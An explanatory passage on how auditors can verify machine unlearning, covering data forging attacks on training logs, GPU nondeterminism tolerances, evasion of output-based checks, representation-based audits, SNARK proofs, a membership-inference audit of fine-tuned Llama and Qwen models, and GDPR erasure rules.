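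However, an auditor can't always insist on an exact match. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repetitions of the same training step differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and graphics processors (GPUs) set that order while running to save time. With this optimisation switched off, the same type of GPU reproduced each training step of a small digit classifier exactly, but a different type still gave a difference of about 10⁻⁶.

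Suliman and colleagues then compared this ordinary noise with the errors from forging. When every example in a batch had to be removed, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest ordinary error, except in bfloat16, a less precise number format, where they were about 100 times as large.

Replacing a single example in a large batch was easier, but the error varied widely, from about ten times the ordinary noise to nearly 100,000 times. In bfloat16 it could be no larger than the noise. Since a record normally appears once per pass over the data, a developer has to replace it many times, and a single step with an error clearly above the noise is enough to reveal the forgery.

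The auditor still has to choose a tolerance. For example, repeating a step on an RTX 4090 might typically change the result by 10⁻⁸, but an honest developer's log from a Tesla V100 could be off by 10⁻⁶. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the auditor would reject that log, while a looser tolerance makes forging easier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh) describes a way to make training give identical results on different types of GPU. That would let auditors demand an exact match more often, provided the developer had trained this way from the start.

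*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why good replacements are rare. Its bound on how much of the space of possible data could serve as a replacement is

h^((d − r)/2),

where h is the tolerance, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects training. With h = 0.01 and d − r = 10, this is one part in ten billion. Random guessing would almost never find such a replacement, though a developer can search more cleverly than that. Suliman and colleagues suspect that even a good search would fail if the match had to be exact. In their analysis there may be infinitely many solutions, but hardly any are valid data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

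These replies make it much less plausible that a developer could fake a log without a careful auditor noticing. They don't help someone who has only the final weights, because Baluta and colleagues' conditions apply to recorded steps. So Thudi and colleagues are still right that weights alone can't prove that a data record was never used.

But weights can be good evidence that a record *was* used. If a model reproduces a long private letter word for word, the developer probably trained on it, even if some other dataset could in principle have led to the same weights.

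Thudi and colleagues also say that their result invalidates existing approximate approaches to unlearning, but this claim is too strong for methods with an (ε, δ) guarantee. That guarantee compares how often unlearning and retraining produce each possible model when the developer draws batches in the ordinary way. Hand-picking batches to reproduce the original model is a different procedure. Thudi and colleagues point out that a special sampling rule could make the whole distributions match, but the comparison would then be with a kind of retraining that nobody would normally do. Their argument does show that an (ε, δ) guarantee is of little use to an outsider who can't check which procedure the developer ran.

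### What an outsider can check

Someone who can only query a model can test its accuracy on the forgotten data or try membership inference. These tests cover only a finite set of queries, and the developer controls the answers. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, gives doubts about providers' honesty as the main reason for verification.

A data owner can prepare for this by planting distinctive examples before handing over the data, for instance by adding a small coloured square to some photos and giving them all the same wrong label. If the model still gives that label to photos with the square, the planted photos still influence it. If it doesn't, the developer may have removed their influence or only the response to the square. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that the owner must plant the examples before training and that most such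 schemes cover only a small set chosen in advance. These schemes can't help someone who only learns years later that a model was trained on their photos.

Dishonest developers can also evade such checks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, divided existing verification strategies into two types and showed that a developer could pass either type while keeping information from the data it claimed to have unlearned. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, changed the outputs of image classifiers without changing how the models represented the images internally. The models passed output-based tests about 97% of the time, whether the request was to forget a whole class or particular images.

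Zhou and colleagues propose examining the model's internal representations instead. Their auditor runs the forgotten images and a matched group of retained ones through both the original and the unlearned model, then measures four kinds of change, including how far each image's representation has moved and whether its nearest neighbours are the same. The forgotten images must show more change than the retained ones on at least two measures, and the difference must be larger than random regroupings of the images would produce.

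This check was right 98.9% of the time for whole classes and 94.9% for particular images, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. The auditor needs both models and must be sure the readings come from them.

Passing also doesn't mean that the model resembles a retrained one. The genuine unlearning methods in the experiments included SCRUB, and light fine-tuning restored what SCRUB had made the model forget about airplanes. The check can show that something specific to the forget set happened inside the model, which helps catch a developer who did nothing, but it can't show whether the unlearning was sufficient.

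### Proving that a computation took place

In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) ask the developer for a cryptographic proof that it carried out the unlearning procedure. They use SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation followed stated rules. Checking a SNARK takes much less work than repeating the computation and doesn't require the whole dataset.

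Whenever the data change, the developer proves that the new model came from the new dataset by a training or unlearning procedure agreed in advance. The person who requested the deletion also gets a proof that their record is not in the new dataset. This second proof relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data that are practically impossible to fake. The developer must also provide proofs for later updates, since otherwise it could delete a record for the audit and then put it back.

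The value of the proof depends on the unlearning procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented three: retraining, amnesiac unlearning, and a method that raises the loss on the deleted record. A valid proof of retraining supports a claim of exact unlearning, but a valid proof of amnesiac unlearning shows only that the developer subtracted the right updates. A person using the model through a website would also need to know that the website runs the model covered by the proof.

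Another gap is that a developer could delete a photo and add it again under a new identifier, because the scheme gives every record a unique one. A public register of added records might reveal the second copy, but not whether the developer cheated or another user honestly supplied the same picture. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open.

Thudi and colleagues add that proving which data a step used doesn't stop a developer from choosing convenient data for that step, so they suggest controlling where the data come from. Setting the batches with a random seed that the developer can't choose would be another safeguard. *zkUnlearner* (2025) tries to build resistance to forging into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

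So far, the main obstacle is model size. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks with two-class problems, and these models are much smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

### Testing the test on a retrained model

A developer and an auditor who trust each other still have to decide what counts as evidence. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, propose an audit for data used to fine-tune a language model. Before using a membership inference test on an unlearned model, they check that the test gives the right answer for a retrained one.

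They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on sets of 1,000 records, 200 of which had to be forgotten. The records were scientific abstracts from ArxivMIA or book passages from BookMIA. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Their membership test compared the forgotten records with records not used in fine-tuning. They counted the test only if the retrained model's average AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55, which is close to guessing.

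| Retrained model's AUC | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, an exactly retrained model would have failed the forgetting test, probably because the forgotten passages and the passages they were compared with came from different sets of books. BookMIA's labels separate books that were probably in a model's pretraining data from books that probably weren't, while the audit concerned fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder compared the forgotten passages with unused ones from the same set of books, the retrained Qwen model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They devised this correction after seeing the problem and tried it only on Qwen, so the result doesn't show that BookMIA is unsuitable in general.

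Once the membership test has passed, an unlearned model has to meet three main conditions, all with the same seed:

- Its own membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its loss on the forgotten records has risen by at least half as much as retraining would raise it, while its loss on retained records has moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is at most 10% higher than before on both retained and new records.

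Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 on the forgotten records and the retrained model has a loss of 2.5. An unlearned model with a loss of 2.3 is 60% of the way from the original to the retrained model, which is enough as long as its loss on the retained records has changed by no more than 0.1.

Gulati and Wunder also measured how much the loss changes without any deletion. Fine-tuning again on all the data with a new seed moved the loss on the forget set by less than 1% of the change caused by retraining. A routine update on 200 new records moved it by 13% on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. A small rise in loss is therefore poor evidence of deletion if the developer has also updated the model for other reasons.

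On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained model met every condition with all three seeds. None of the tested versions of gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB did. If the auditors had checked only the average membership AUC, they would have approved four of the seven main gradient ascent settings. Those four settings made the model useless, raising perplexity on retained records to at least 12 times its previous level and, in the worst case, to nearly 50 million times.

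The audit depends on retraining, but not for every request. A developer could retrain a few times to validate the tests, then use the tests to judge methods that need less compute on later requests. If the developer has enough compute to retrain for a particular request, it can release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder don't claim their approach works for pretraining data.

Passing the audit would support a claim only about the tests it lists. The audit doesn't check whether the deleted records return after further training, and a model can pass after only half the change that retraining would make. Gulati and Wunder describe their thresholds as engineering tolerances and warn that a stronger attack might still find the deleted records. Their results come from two small models and a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added components.

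What the evidence can show also depends on who receives it. An auditor with both the original and the unlearned model can see on which records the two models differ most, while an ordinary user has only the new model. Comparing the two models ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. But if deletions were rare, many of the records flagged as deleted would not be. If a detector flags 95% of deleted records and 1% of the others, and there is one deleted record for every 100 others, it flags on average 0.95 records correctly and one wrongly. Gulati and Wunder estimate that, at that ratio, 37% to 79% of the records flagged by their best detectors would have been deleted.

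### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. As Gulati and Wunder note, it doesn't define how to test what remains of those data in a trained model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Meeting the retraining standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing this test. A model retrained without Maria's records might still reveal somebody else's, and so fail. An unlearned model might pass because it reveals nobody's data, even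 if it behaves quite unlike a retrained one.

The Opinion also says that regulators may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, depending on the circumstances, the model itself. American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Because the order didn't require an unlearned model, there was none to compare with a retrained one.
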